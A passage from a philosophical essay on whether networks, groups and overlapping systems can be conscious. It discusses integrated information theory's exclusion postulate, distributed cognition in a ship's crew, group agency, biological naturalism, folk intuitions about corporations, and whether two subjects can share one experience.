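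But two things can have definite borders and still overlap, as France and the European Union do when one lies inside the other. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, notes that David Chalmers has criticised the idea that experience presents itself as non-overlapping. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, develops an objection of this kind using one of Tononi's own examples. In it, a man at a piano sees his hands and a blue book, and does not also have a lesser experience of the same scene in black and white. Blackmon accepts this as a description of one subject, but replies that it assumes there is only one. Another subject in the same brain could have the black-and-white experience, and the first could not discover this by introspection. If a brain did contain several subjects, each might therefore sincerely report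 that it was the only one.

This objection seems right. The ban limits how many experiences there can be in one place, and that limit does not follow from an axiom about what a single experience is like.

Tononi also defends the ban by appeal to Occam's razor, the rule that we should not assume more things than we need. He argues that accepting one causal structure over a set of units is simpler than accepting a multitude of overlapping ones that would make no further difference. Blackmon replies that this reduces the number of subjects but complicates the theory elsewhere, because a system's consciousness now depends on a comparison with other systems. He adds that recognising the parts of something doesn't add anything to the world, just as counting a cake's halves doesn't make the cake bigger. The cake comparison is less convincing than the first reply. The halves of a brain are nothing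 beyond the brain itself, but the two sides disagree about whether a second experience would be something extra.

### Blackmon's exact duplicates

Blackmon's main argument is that the ban wrongly makes consciousness depend on more than a thing's intrinsic properties, which are the properties any exact physical duplicate of it would also have. Your blood type is intrinsic, but your access to Wi-Fi is not, because a duplicate of you could be somewhere without Wi-Fi. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, like blood type.

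He calls this the placement argument, and it goes as follows:

1. A system S is part of a larger system T. T has more integrated information than anything that overlaps it, so T is conscious and S is not.
2. S* is an exact physical duplicate of S, but it is not part of a larger system like T. It receives the same signals as S at the same times, perhaps from simple devices that play a fixed sequence.
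3. Nothing that overlaps S* has more integrated information than S* does, so S* is conscious.
4. S and S* are physically identical, but only one of them is conscious. So on IIT consciousness is not intrinsic.

The pair of A and B in version 2 could serve as S*. If someone built an exact copy of the pair into a far more integrated network and gave it the same signals, the copy would have no experience of its own, although its nodes would do exactly what A and B do.

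Such a copy would be a zombie, like Mary's duplicate. On Blackmon's reading of IIT, zombies could exist, and simple ones probably do, though most philosophers treat them as a thought experiment. On that reading, neuroscientists could turn you into a zombie by connecting the conscious region of your brain to a suitable larger system, without changing how that region behaves.

The postulate would also let you learn a surprising amount by reasoning alone. If you know that IIT is true and that you are conscious, you can conclude that no larger system that contains the conscious part of your brain has more integrated information than that part does. Your zombie duplicate would go through the same steps and reach a false conclusion.

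A defender of IIT can accept all this and say that our intuitions about duplicates are unreliable. The result is still awkward for IIT because its axioms call experience "intrinsic", although in the axioms the word means that an experience exists for itself, not that duplicates must have the same experience.

### Mørch's three claims

Mørch illustrates the problem with a grid of connected brains. When the grid has ten brains, each brain has far more integrated information than the grid. As more brains join, the grid's total slowly rises while each brain's stays the same. Eventually, perhaps with the trillionth brain, the grid has more than any single brain. Every brain in it then loses consciousness at once, including brains so far away that the new connection has had no effect on them. Tononi told Mørch that any noise in the connections would stop the total from rising indefinitely. She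 replies that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and that a physical grid could still have more integrated information than conscious parts that are simpler than brains.

She argues that this is not just a problem for IIT, because almost every theory of consciousness has to give up one of three claims:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems do not overlap.
- More basic properties, such as physical ones, constitute consciousness.

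The ban on overlap conflicts with the claim that consciousness is intrinsic. A whole brain contains a slightly smaller system, the same brain minus one neuron. If consciousness consists in some organisation of neurons, the smaller system almost certainly has enough of it to be conscious, because people don't lose consciousness when one neuron dies. If consciousness is also intrinsic, a neuron outside the smaller system can't stop that system from being conscious. So both systems are conscious, and they overlap. Mørch applies the same reasoning to global workspace theory, which has no exclusion postulate.

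IIT currently gives up the first claim. It could instead give up the second by dropping the exclusion postulate, but then a person's consciousness would overlap with that of countless larger and smaller systems, from pieces of their brain to the solar system. In version 3 of the corridor network, every candidate with φₛ above zero would be conscious, and they would all share C. Mørch points out that dropping the postulate would still not make consciousness fully intrinsic, because integrated information depends partly on background conditions outside the system.

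Mørch tentatively prefers to give up the third claim. Having the most integrated information would then cause consciousness without being identical to it, and an intrinsic property can have an outside cause. The usual objection is that if every physical event already has a sufficient physical cause, a non-physical consciousness seems to have nothing left to cause. She thinks the drawbacks of this option are less serious for IIT than one might expect.

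Blackmon thinks that this option fails because S* is conscious and S is not, whether integrated information causes consciousness or is identical to it. He and Mørch partly disagree about what "intrinsic" means. For Mørch, an intrinsic property may depend causally on other things as long as they do not help to constitute it. Blackmon requires that any physical duplicate of a thing with the property also have it, and by that test her solution does not make consciousness intrinsic. He instead accepts overlap, and finds some support for it in reports from patients whose doctors put each half of the brain to sleep in turn. If Mørch's 2025 argument that overlap is contradictory works, it rules out his solution.

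### The evidence so far

Philosophical problems with one postulate would matter less if experiments strongly supported the whole theory. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* describes IIT 4.0 as one of the leading frameworks in the neuroscience of consciousness, and the theory fits some striking facts. For example, the cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex but does not seem to contribute to consciousness. Tononi and his colleagues attribute this to its division into modules, which would make its conscious systems small. This is only weak evidence for IIT, because the cerebellum could also be the wrong kind of network under a theory that requires loops or a workspace.

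The Cogitate Consortium tested IIT more directly through an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicts. Its comparison of IIT and global workspace theory appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at pictures that stayed on screen for different lengths of time. As IIT predicted, some activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the picture did. But the researchers did not find that areas there stayed synchronised with one another throughout, as IIT also predicted. Some of workspace theory's predictions failed too. For example, the researchers generally did not find the burst of activity it predicted when the picture disappeared.

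Some critics doubt that IIT belongs in such a contest. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, and a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* renewed the criticism in 2025. Tononi and his colleagues published a reply. Part of the hostility comes from what the theory implies about simple machines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that repetitive grids could have enormous integrated information, and Tononi accepted that such grids could be highly conscious. Others use the "unfolding argument" to claim that experiments on behaviour could never confirm the theory. "Pseudoscience" seems too strong a label, because IIT made a risky prediction about synchrony that turned out to be wrong.

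However, the experiment did not test the exclusion postulate. Its predictions concerned where and when activity would occur, and it did not compare φₛ in overlapping parts of the brain. Marshall and colleagues give priority to the prediction that the part of the brain with the most φₛ is the part that supports consciousness. Nobody can yet check this directly because, according to Mayeux, exact calculations become impractical at roughly a dozen units. For now, anyone who uses IIT to rule out overlapping minds relies on the arguments about borders and simplicity.

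## The view that groups and networks think without experiencing

Someone can accept that a network perceives, remembers and decides as a whole and still reject the network claim. On this view, a group's members may have experiences, but the group thinks without having any of its own. This fits the way people ordinarily talk, as when a newspaper reports that a bank knew about a fraud without suggesting that the bank felt anything.

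### How a crew finds its position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins gave the best-known example of thinking spread over several people in his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). He studied how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land, which they did every few minutes:

1. A recorder, who watches the clock, tells two sailors on opposite sides of the ship when to take bearings.
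2. Each sailor looks at a landmark through a sight and reads its compass direction to the recorder by telephone.
3. The recorder writes the bearings in a log, and a plotter draws a line on the chart for each one.
4. Three lines usually form a small triangle, which shows roughly where the ship is. The plotter then estimates where it will be next and chooses new landmarks.

Hutchins treated the ship's crew and instruments as a single cognitive system, an approach called distributed cognition. The system turns the directions of landmarks into numbers, then into lines, and finally into the ship's position. The sailors at the sights don't need to know that position, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmarks. The log stores earlier bearings, so nobody has to remember them.

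When the ship's main compass failed, each bearing suddenly needed several corrections. Hutchins saw the plotter and the recorder gradually settle into an efficient way of dividing up the arithmetic. Neither had planned it, so the method belonged, at least at first, to the pair. This counts against the objection that the plotter does the real thinking and everyone else just supplies data.

We can explain every step of this work without mentioning any experience of the crew as a whole, which is probably the best reason to think there isn't any. It isn't conclusive because, as Schwitzgebel replied to Kammerer, we could also explain what a person's cells do without mentioning the person's experience. But we don't know from our own case that crews can have experience, as Block pointed out about nations. So the example puts the burden of proof on those who think that crews have experience.

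### What a group gains by organising itself

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, distinguishes thinking from experience more precisely. He defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A well-organised company or court can meet these conditions. It can also be "conscious" in the sense of being aware, which requires only that it can use and report information. List says his own university has something like sleep, because its offices close for the holidays and it then responds only to emergencies. He thinks such awareness is real, not just a metaphor, but that it leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be the university.

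A group can be aware of something that none of its members knows. Kramer's example is a group that has worked out the most common age among its members, although each member knows only their own age.

A group's decisions can also differ from those of most of its members. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have made much of this point. Suppose three guards have agreed to sound an alarm only if someone is moving in a building and the building is closed:

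| | Is someone moving? | Is the building closed? | Sound the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guard 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Guard 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the guards vote on all three questions, the group contradicts itself. It can avoid this by voting only on the first two and deriving the third answer from the results, but then it sounds an alarm that most of its members oppose. Pettit argues that a group that keeps its judgements consistent in this way has a mind of its own, which others can reason with and hold to its commitments.

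Pettit's 2018 article "Consciousness Incorporated" argues that incorporated groups have consciousness of some kind. Pettit hopes that this kind is enough "to engage philosophical interest" without being too "challenging and mysterious". In *Flavors of Group Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2019) could not tell exactly what this commits Pettit to saying about group experience.

The voting procedure gives a group only a consistent point of view to act from. Three electronic nodes could follow the same procedure, and it doesn't require them or the network to feel anything. Even moral agency may not require experience. *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) argues that firms can act on moral principles, and even set such principles for themselves, without being conscious.

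### List's argument from integrated information

List needs a theory of when experience occurs to get from the claim that groups could think without experience to the claim that they do. His conclusion depends heavily on which theory he uses. He accepts that a group could have a global workspace and could form thoughts about its own thoughts. Some theories treat one or the other as the mark of consciousness, but he rejects them, partly because he doubts that workspace theory explains why widely available information should be experienced at all.

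He relies instead on IIT, and only on the claim that a high level of consciousness requires a high Φ. He uses a simplified version of Φ, which is low if the system can be divided into two parts that don't depend much on each other.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in companies, courts and states:

- They consist largely of self-contained units, such as departments, that depend more on their own members than on one another.
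- A central body such as a board of directors would keep working fairly well if a random process replaced some of its members.
- The members do most of the information processing in their own heads, a possibility that Chalmers had also raised.

He concludes that a typical group has a far lower Φ than a mouse's brain, and so has at most a tiny amount of experience. He adds that IIT's exclusion postulate would rule out even that, because each member presumably has a higher Φ than the group.

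In support of IIT, List cites experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse. In conscious people, the pulse sets off a complex pattern of activity across the cortex. When consciousness fades, the response stays local or becomes widespread but uniform. These results suggest that integration matters in brains, but they don't show that it is what matters in every system. Other theories that stress communication between brain areas could also explain the results.

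### Would the argument apply to a denser network?

Kramer replies that List chose loosely organised groups. If one player in a tennis doubles pair started moving at random, the other would have to play very differently. Soldiers in battle constantly tell one another what they see, and long-term couples often rely on each other to remember things. Kramer suggests that such groups might have experience only while they work on a shared task, and that a platoon might see and hear but have no sense of touch.

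The tennis example is a good reply to List's point about random replacement, but Kramer also changes what the theory measures. He counts mainly the information that matters for the group's task, whereas Φ concerns all the ways a system's physical parts affect one another, whether or not they matter for any task. Two tennis players may depend on each other completely to win a point while exchanging far less information than the halves of either player's brain do.

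List's reasons are much weaker for a network of simple nodes. A designer could connect every node to every other, so that no part was self-contained. The effect of random replacement depends on the rule the nodes follow. Suppose nine directors vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no, and the majority wins. Replacing one director's vote with a coin toss changes the result only about 14 per cent of the time, because one vote matters only when the other eight split evenly. If the board instead said yes whenever an odd number of directors voted yes, the coin toss would change the result half the time. A company would be unlikely to use the second rule, but it is easy to build into a circuit.

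The point about processing inside the members suggests only that a group integrates less information than a person. A group could integrate far less than a person and still integrate as much as a mouse. The point also doesn't apply to nodes that do almost nothing alone, like the counters in the corridor. The exclusion postulate wouldn't help List here either, since such simple nodes might have no Φ of their own to exclude the whole with.

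List allows that a "science-fiction" group could have a higher Φ. His argument therefore gives those who accept IIT a good reason to doubt that today's companies have much experience, but it does not show that networks in general think without experiencing. IIT could support the opposite conclusion about a densely connected network of simple nodes.

### The biological view

If experience depends on features of living bodies, however, adding more links between electronic nodes won't produce it. The philosopher John Searle defended a version of this view, which he called biological naturalism. He held that brain processes cause consciousness much as stomach processes cause digestion. A computer can simulate a stomach in detail without digesting anything, and Searle thought it could also simulate a brain without experiencing anything.

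Searle allowed that an artificial system might be conscious if it had the same power to cause consciousness that brains have, but he left it to neuroscience to discover what gives brains this power. Without an answer, we can't tell whether a given circuit has it. The comparison with digestion also assumes that a simulation of experience wouldn't be experience, which functionalists deny. A simulated stomach digests no food, but a simulated calculator does add, so we would need to know whether experience is more like digestion or addition.

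In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth tries to identify which features of living things matter for consciousness. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and uses these predictions to keep things like temperature and blood chemistry within the limits an animal needs to survive. Seth suggests that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from this regulation. He also argues that the regulation extends down to individual cells, which must continually rebuild themselves to stay alive. A program can run on many different computers, but we may not be able to separate what a neuron does from what keeps it alive. Seth presents this view as a plausible but unproven alternative to functionalism.

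If Seth is right, the node claim and the network claim are both false for the corridor, in all three versions. The counters regulate nothing, and they would work just as well if someone else had to replace their parts every week. A node that monitored its own battery would be only slightly closer to a living thing. The view's implications for a ship's crew are less clear, because the crew's members are alive but the crew has no metabolism apart from theirs.

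The obvious evidence for the biological view is that everything we confidently regard as conscious is alive. But these creatures also share other features, such as having nervous systems and having evolved, and the correlation doesn't show which of these features matters, or whether they matter only because they produce the right organisation. List adds that a living brain isn't enough for consciousness, since people in comas have one. Synchronised brain activity isn't enough either, because people lose consciousness during generalised seizures, when their neurons fire intensely and in synchrony.

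Seth offers more than a correlation, because bodily regulation could help explain why hunger and fear feel good or bad. But a machine could also regulate itself, so if regulation is what matters, a suitable robot might be conscious too. If what matters is that cells rebuild themselves, ordinary robots are excluded, but Seth needs to explain why this should produce experience in animals when bacteria do it too, apparently without any. He could answer that experience needs both, and that no machine can regulate itself as a living body does unless it is made in much the same way. That may be true, but nobody has shown it. For now, the biological view gives us reason to be less confident that electronic nodes could have experience, but it doesn't rule it out.

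### What people say about companies

Many philosophers also appeal to the common-sense view that companies have beliefs and plans but no feelings. In studies published in 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested whether people think this way. Sytsma and Machery describe these studies and report their own follow-ups in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*.

In one of the original studies, people read ten sentences about a company called Acme Corp. and rated them from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). The five about states such as beliefs and intentions had average ratings from 5.2 to 6.6, while the five about experiences such as joy and pain had averages from 2.1 to 4.7. Sytsma and Machery found much the same gap when they repeated the study with 51 students.

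They doubt that the gap has anything to do with experience. Acme can't smile or cry, and people may find it odd to call the company joyful for that reason. Another 22 students gave "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" an average of 1.2 and "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" 6.7, so the students were clearly sensitive to what companies can do.

Knobe and Prinz had another result that seemed to avoid this problem. Sentences about the same company got much lower ratings when they included the word "feeling". But the phrase "the court's recent ruling", which gave the reason Acme was upset, appeared only in the sentence without "feeling". When Sytsma and Machery moved that phrase to the "feeling" sentence, its ratings were slightly higher than those of the sentence without "feeling", though neither difference was statistically significant.

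They took this to show that the extra phrase had caused the original result. But their sentences weren't matched either, and the two sets of ratings together suggest that the word "feeling" may matter too:

| Sentence | Regret | Upset | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "feeling", says about what | 6.1 | 5.3 | Knobe and Prinz |
| "Feeling", says about what | 3.9 | 3.9 | Sytsma and Machery |
| No "feeling", doesn't say about what | 3.2 | 3.0 | Sytsma and Machery |
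| "Feeling", doesn't say about what | 2.8 | 1.9 | Knobe and Prinz |

The version with "feeling" has the lower rating whether or not the sentence says what the regret or upset is about. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies had different participants. Sytsma and Machery also ran a properly matched test with 48 students, who read that Acme had slowed down to reflect on its mistakes. "Acme Corporation is depressed" averaged 4.1 and "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" averaged 4.0. That counts against a large effect of the word "feeling", but the test could easily have missed a small one.

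People's intuitions don't clearly support the biological view either. Knobe and Prinz asked people about a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think and complain. The average rating for whether it could feel happy or sad was 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme, although a chair is no more alive than a company. In later work that Knobe describes in *Scientific American*, people gave the same pattern of answers about God as about Google, which suggests that their doubts aren't specifically about things made up of other minds. List also cites a 2010 study by Bryce Huebner and colleagues, who concluded that the intuition that there is nothing it is like to be a group is partly culturally specific.

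Although such studies are good evidence of how people use words like "feel", they are weak evidence of what has experience. People learn to apply these words to humans and animals, whose feelings show in their faces and behaviour, and nobody has been able to test whether the same cues work for companies. A sentence about a network's feelings would sound just as weird if the network had experiences it couldn't express.

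## Can two subjects have the same experience?

Suppose nodes can have experiences, and A and B each have one when someone walks past s3 and s4. They might have two experiences that are alike, or they might share a single one. Anyone who thinks a person and the person's brain are both conscious faces a similar choice. When the person has a headache, either there are two headaches or the person and the brain have the same one.

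Most people would say that A and B have two experiences, because experiences seem private. Roelofs's doctoral thesis, *Combining Minds* (2015), which Roelofs developed into a book in 2019, argues that one experience can have several subjects. It defends only the possibility of sharing and leaves open whether any brain region or nation is conscious.

### A weaker kind of privacy

On the strict view of privacy, one subject's experience can never belong to another. Roelofs argues that a weaker rule preserves what is distinctive about privacy and still lets a whole share the experiences of its parts. The proviso in the example of the twins' liver suggests that, under such a rule, two subjects can share an experience only if they have a part in common. A doctor and a patient have no part in common, so the doctor can't have the patient's headache. The strict rule also implies this, so we can't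 use everyday cases like this one to decide which rule is right.

In *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, Roelofs imagines a human body with one brain in its head and another in its foot, and applies to it the test of sensitivity and control that distinguished the organism from the solar system. If the two brains run the body together, the body has the experiences of both, and there are three subjects: each brain and the whole body.

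This account supports the network claim more than the sharing claim. If A and B are conscious and help to run the network, the network has A's experiences and B's. But A doesn't get B's experiences as a result, because neither node is part of the other. To share an experience in this way, A and B would need a conscious part in common. In version 1 the only candidates are s3 and s4, which only switch between 0 and 1. Version 3 is more promising because, if C is conscious, the loop of A and C and the loop of B and C could both have C's experience.

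Having two experiences is also different from having them together. Roelofs notes that two well-trained people could control one robot smoothly without their experiences being much more unified than in ordinary social life. Something further must unify the experiences of a normal brain. Roelofs calls it "phenomenal binding" and admits that this is only a name for something we don't understand.

### Two subjects and one stream

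The idea that an experience can have several subjects would, if true, also help with a puzzle about counting minds. A person's brain, head and upper body all seem to contain what it takes to think, yet we want to say there is only one mind there. Roelofs answers that several subjects can have a single stream of consciousness, following an analysis C. S. Sutton published in 2014. On this analysis, the subjects are conscious in a "non-summative" way, so counting more of them doesn't add consciousness.

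If a wallet with £20 in it is inside a bag, the wallet and the bag both contain £20, but there is only £20 to spend. Two things can therefore have the same item without doubling it, but it doesn't follow that two things can have the same experience.

Roelofs gives a more direct example in *Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict*. Jekyll and Hyde, the respectable doctor and the villain of Stevenson's story, usually take turns controlling one body. Roelofs imagines that they are both present at once and share a single field of sensations. When someone pricks the body's finger, there is one pain. Hyde is outraged and wants revenge, while Jekyll wonders why anyone would do it. Roelofs counts three subjects: Jekyll, Hyde, and a less unified subject made up of both.

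The example makes sharing easier to picture, but it stipulates that there is only one pain. A critic could say there are two pains with one cause, or one subject with two conflicting reactions. The strongest reason to count one pain is that a single body processes the prick once, before the two personalities react to it. A and B share no such processing in version 1, because each node processes the signals from s3 and s4 on its own.

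### Does context change every experience?

According to Basile (2010), in *It Must be True*, sharing would make an experience differ from itself. Basile is writing about panpsychism, the view that experience exists throughout nature, and asks whether a neuron and the person it belongs to could have an experience in common. The argument applies equally well to A and B. It uses two ideas from the philosopher and psychologist William James:

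- An experience is nothing more than the way it feels. A pain that felt different would be a different pain.
- The way an experience feels depends on what else the subject is experiencing. Coffee in Naples doesn't taste quite like coffee in Edinburgh, because the colours, sounds and smells around the drinker are different.

Now let E be the experience that A and B supposedly share when someone passes s3 and s4:

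1. E is the same as E-as-A-feels-it, because an experience is just the way it feels.
2. For the same reason, E is the same as E-as-B-feels-it.
3. E-as-A-feels-it differs from E-as-B-feels-it, because A also experiences what s1 and s2 report, while B experiences what s5 and s6 report.
4. So E differs from E, which is impossible.

James recognised a contradiction of this kind, but he gave up the ordinary logic of identity rather than panpsychism. Basile thinks it more reasonable to give up the idea that two subjects can share an experience.

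The third step is the weak one. Basile admits that context may not change everything, and asks whether the red cover of a book would look different without the music playing. Even the coffee example may show less than it seems to, because the smells of a city could change the taste by changing how the drinker's brain processes the coffee. The surroundings would then be one of the causes of the taste, but the same taste might still occur in two different settings.

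Mørch reports another reply, from Roelofs and the philosopher Philip Goff, which works even if context always changes how an experience feels. If A and B share E, what either experiences can affect how E feels, and E can feel the same to both. B's experience of s5 and s6 would then affect A's experience of the middle of the corridor, although A would have no experience of s5 and s6.

In the thesis, Roelofs compares the experiences in a unified group to amodal perception, as when we see a mug as having a hidden back. On this view, each experience in the group indicates the others. A's experience of the middle of the corridor could similarly indicate B's experience of the far end. So Basile's argument succeeds only if the relevant context always lies within a single subject, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

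### Why a subject might need a border

A different argument against sharing starts from what a subject is. *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?* (Miller 2017) used it against cosmopsychism, the view that the whole universe is one mind that contains ours. The argument doesn't depend on size, so it also applies to a brain that contains conscious neurons. Mørch's paper on overlap, still a draft under review in June 2025, extends it to every theory of consciousness.

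She starts from the view, which goes back to Hume, that a subject is only a bundle of experiences. Something must make these experiences one bundle, and the obvious candidate is phenomenal unity. At the red light, this relation joins Mary's experiences of seeing the protesters, feeling the steering wheel and hearing the song on the radio to one another, but not to any experience of the driver behind her.

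But unity alone seems to produce too many subjects. The view of the protesters and the feel of the wheel are unified with each other, yet we don't normally think of that pair as a subject. The reason seems to be that both are also unified with the song, so the pair is only a fragment of Mary. Mørch therefore sets two conditions for a group of experiences to be a subject:

1. The experiences are all unified with one another.
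2. They are unified with nothing else.

On this definition, Mary and the pair can't both be subjects. The table shows what each would require.

| Experiences | For Mary to be a subject | For the pair to be a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters and wheel | Unified | Unified |
| Protesters and song | Unified | Not unified |
| Wheel and song | Unified | Not unified |

Mary's experience of the protesters can't be both unified with her experience of the song and not unified with it. So if Mary is a subject, no smaller set of her experiences is a subject.

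Mørch thinks the same problem rules out every kind of overlap, including the kind that A and B would need. If we call the experiences based on the three pairs of sensors "left", "middle" and "right", then A has left and middle, and B has middle and right. If B is a subject, middle is unified with right. But A can be a subject only if middle is not unified with anything outside A, including right. So A and B can't both be subjects.

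### Partial overlap

This second contradiction is less secure than the one about Mary because it needs a stronger reading of condition 2. Mørch supports the condition by pointing out that if a subject's three experiences were all unified with a fourth, the subject would include the fourth as well. That is a good reason to say that a subject includes everything unified with *all* of its experiences, but not clearly a reason to say that it includes everything unified with *at least one* of them.

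The weaker reading rules out the pair as a subject, since the song is unified with both members of the pair. But it allows A and B to share an experience. Suppose left is unified with middle, and middle with right, but left is not unified with right. Then nothing outside A is unified with both of A's experiences, and nothing outside B is unified with both of B's. Each is a complete bundle, and they have middle in common. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition of a subject, the largest set of experiences that all occur together, would also allow this.

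Philosophers call this arrangement partial unity, and some use it to describe people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. Partial unity is hard to imagine. According to Miller, some philosophers conclude from this sort of difficulty that a state is impossible, although others who work on unity are sceptical of the method. We might also fail to imagine it simply because nobody in this arrangement experiences left, middle and right all at once. A's experience would be fully unified, and so would B's, and there would be no third point of view from which to notice the gap.

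So the argument from borders counts more strongly against a subject inside another subject than against two subjects that partly overlap. It also concerns experiences, whereas the node claim and the network claim concern physical systems. Mørch infers that a conscious system can't have conscious parts, which would give integrated information theory's exclusion postulate the support it needs. But her conclusion follows only if the experience of the whole would include the experiences of the parts. If Block's nation of China were conscious, its experience might contain none of its citizens' experiences. The border around each bundle of experiences would then be intact, even though the citizens would be parts of the nation. Mørch suggests that conjoined twins with connected brains have separate copies of a sensation rather than sharing one.

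### Ways to avoid the contradiction

The contradiction arises only if a subject is a bundle. If subjects are things in their own right, as Descartes thought, one experience could belong to two of them, just as one book can be both in a box and in the room where the box is. Mørch accepts that this is consistent but thinks we have no reason to believe in such subjects. As Hume argued, when we look inward we find experiences and never a separate thing that has them. A traditional reply, from Kant, is that we need a subject to explain why one person's experiences are unified. Mørch answers that a relation between the experiences explains this just as well. Separate subjects would add a new kind of thing to the world without explaining anything more, and assigning two subjects to one experience would add even more.

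This is a reasonable objection to believing in souls, but it has less force against someone who thinks that a subject is a physical system, such as a brain or a node, because everyone already accepts that brains and nodes exist. That person still has to explain how one experience could belong to two overlapping systems, but the definition of a bundle doesn't make this contradictory for them.

Someone who prefers bundles could suppose there are two kinds of unity. All of Mary's experiences would be unified in the ordinary way, while her view of the protesters and the feel of the wheel would also be unified in a second way that excluded the song. Mørch replies that the only unifying relation we know of is the one that joins all of our own experiences, and that we can't form a positive idea of another. Two exactly similar relations wouldn't help, because nothing would distinguish them when they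 held between the same two experiences.

Mørch allows for looser groupings within an experience. Everything Mary sees is visual, for instance, and a colour and a shape can go together because they belong to the same car. But these groupings don't separate one subject from another. Jekyll and Hyde may be groupings of this kind, since they are distinct mainly because their desires conflict. Mørch could describe them as one subject with two personalities.

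Miller prefers to treat unity as relative to a subject. Suppose one playlist has three songs and another has only the first two. The first and third songs are together on the long playlist but not on the short one. This isn't a contradiction, because songs are together only on a particular playlist. Similarly, two experiences could be unified for a larger subject but not for a smaller one that has only one of them. Miller argues that this fits how we already think, since we expect unity to be unity for someone and don't expect a subject to feel a connection with an experience it doesn't have.

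The playlist comparison also shows a drawback of Miller's solution. We can say which songs are together on which playlist because each playlist is a separate item with its own name. If a subject is only a bundle of experiences, we have to know which experiences are unified before we can say which subjects there are, so we can't explain unity in terms of subjects. Mørch objects that the solution seems to presuppose subjects that are distinct from their experiences. Miller also suspects that philosophers who identify subjects with experiences can't use it. Anyone who thinks subjects are brains or nodes can still use it, because we can identify brains and nodes without mentioning unity.

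Another option is to drop condition 1 and allow what Miller calls "scattered" subjects. The corridor network could then have all of A's experiences and all of B's without having them together. Miller rejects this partly because we can't imagine being such a subject. Allowing scattered subjects would also give the network claim very little content, because that claim is that the network has one experience, and a scattered network would have only a collection of them.

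### Dropping "with nothing else"

Roelofs's solution is to drop condition 2. According to Mørch, Roelofs argues in the 2019 book that any set of unified experiences is a subject in a minimal sense, which requires only a single point of view. Mary's visual experiences would then be a subject. So would those experiences minus one tiny spot, or the song together with the feel of the wheel. Roelofs had observed in the earlier thesis that nobody assumes a person's visual experience has its own subject, so the view is surprising. Roelofs makes it less surprising by adding that most of these minimal subjects are not people and have no coherent psychology.

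Mørch agrees that it would be unfair to reject this view just because it's counterintuitive, since it seems strange mainly because of the overlap. Instead, she tests the two definitions by asking what we can conceive. She finds it inconceivable that a set of experiences could be unified with each other and with nothing else but have no subject. But she can easily conceive of her visual experiences having no subject of their own, although they are unified with each other. She takes this to show that the definition with both conditions is right.

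The test doesn't quite show this. If Mørch is right, any set that meets both conditions is a subject, but the contradiction depends on the reverse, that any subject meets both conditions. Being born in France to two French parents guarantees French citizenship, but people can become citizens in other ways. Similarly, some further feature might make a set of experiences a subject even when its members are unified with something else. Mørch's test gives us a reason to doubt that unity is enough by itself, but no reason to think that a border is the only thing that could be added to it.

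Without that reason, the definition nearly assumes its conclusion, because saying that a subject's experiences can't be unified with anything further is almost saying that the subject can't be part of a larger one. Miller is more cautious and treats the condition as an assumption that a defender of overlap could reject.

Rejecting it has a drawback, however. If every unified set of experiences is a subject, any two groups of Mary's experiences with a member in common are subjects that share an experience. We would then learn little about how many minds the corridor contains from the claim that A and B share an experience. We would learn more by asking whether A's experiences are unified with B's, and the word "subject" doesn't help us answer that.

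### Why we might not notice another subject

Mørch's argument relies on introspection as well as definitions. She observes that no part of her own experience seems to have a border like the one around the whole, and argues that the same must be true of every possible experience. Some people reject overlap simply because they find nobody else in their own minds. Blackmon calls this an argument from ignorance because, as he said about the man at the piano, one subject couldn't discover another by introspection.

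He adds that overlapping subjects would be hard to detect, even for someone who suspected they existed. They would have to work together closely enough to catch a ball or carry hot coffee down a crowded staircase, so they wouldn't normally seem like separate people to each other. One subject might receive the results of another's thinking as ideas that just came to mind. If the two overlapped heavily, most of their experiences would be too similar to tell apart. Any attempt to look for the other subject would also involve both of them.

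Someone who thinks that subjects are bundles can answer part of this. If a smaller subject with a border existed among Mary's experiences, some of her experiences would not be unified with the others. Mary has all of these experiences and finds them unified, so she has evidence against such a subject. Her evidence doesn't count against Roelofs's minimal subjects, because they have no borders. She also has no evidence about whether a larger subject includes her, because the rest of that subject's experiences would not be hers.

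A would be in the same position if it could introspect. It could tell that its experiences of the left and the middle of the corridor were unified, but not whether the experience of the middle was also unified with B's experience of the right.

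## How many subjects would there be?

If subjects can overlap, the corridor network might contain far more of them than the few candidates discussed so far. Its six sensors and three nodes can form 511 different groupings (2⁹ − 1), since each element can be in or out and the empty grouping doesn't count. Of these, 64 contain all three nodes and differ only in which sensors they include, in many cases by just one. If the whole network has an experience, it is hard to see why the network without s1 should have none.

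Most of the other groupings look arbitrary, and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave a reason to ignore them. In *Overlapping Minds*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he pointed out that anyone who believes in a left-brain mind and a right-brain mind must also accept a front-brain mind and a back-brain mind. His answer was that part of a structure counts as a thing only when the relations among its own parts have some significant coherence. The sensors s1 and s6 never affect each other, so on this view the pair isn't a thing and can't be a mind. Minsky still allowed several minds in one brain, and suggested that they could share many parts yet know no more about each other than neighbours on either side of a wall.

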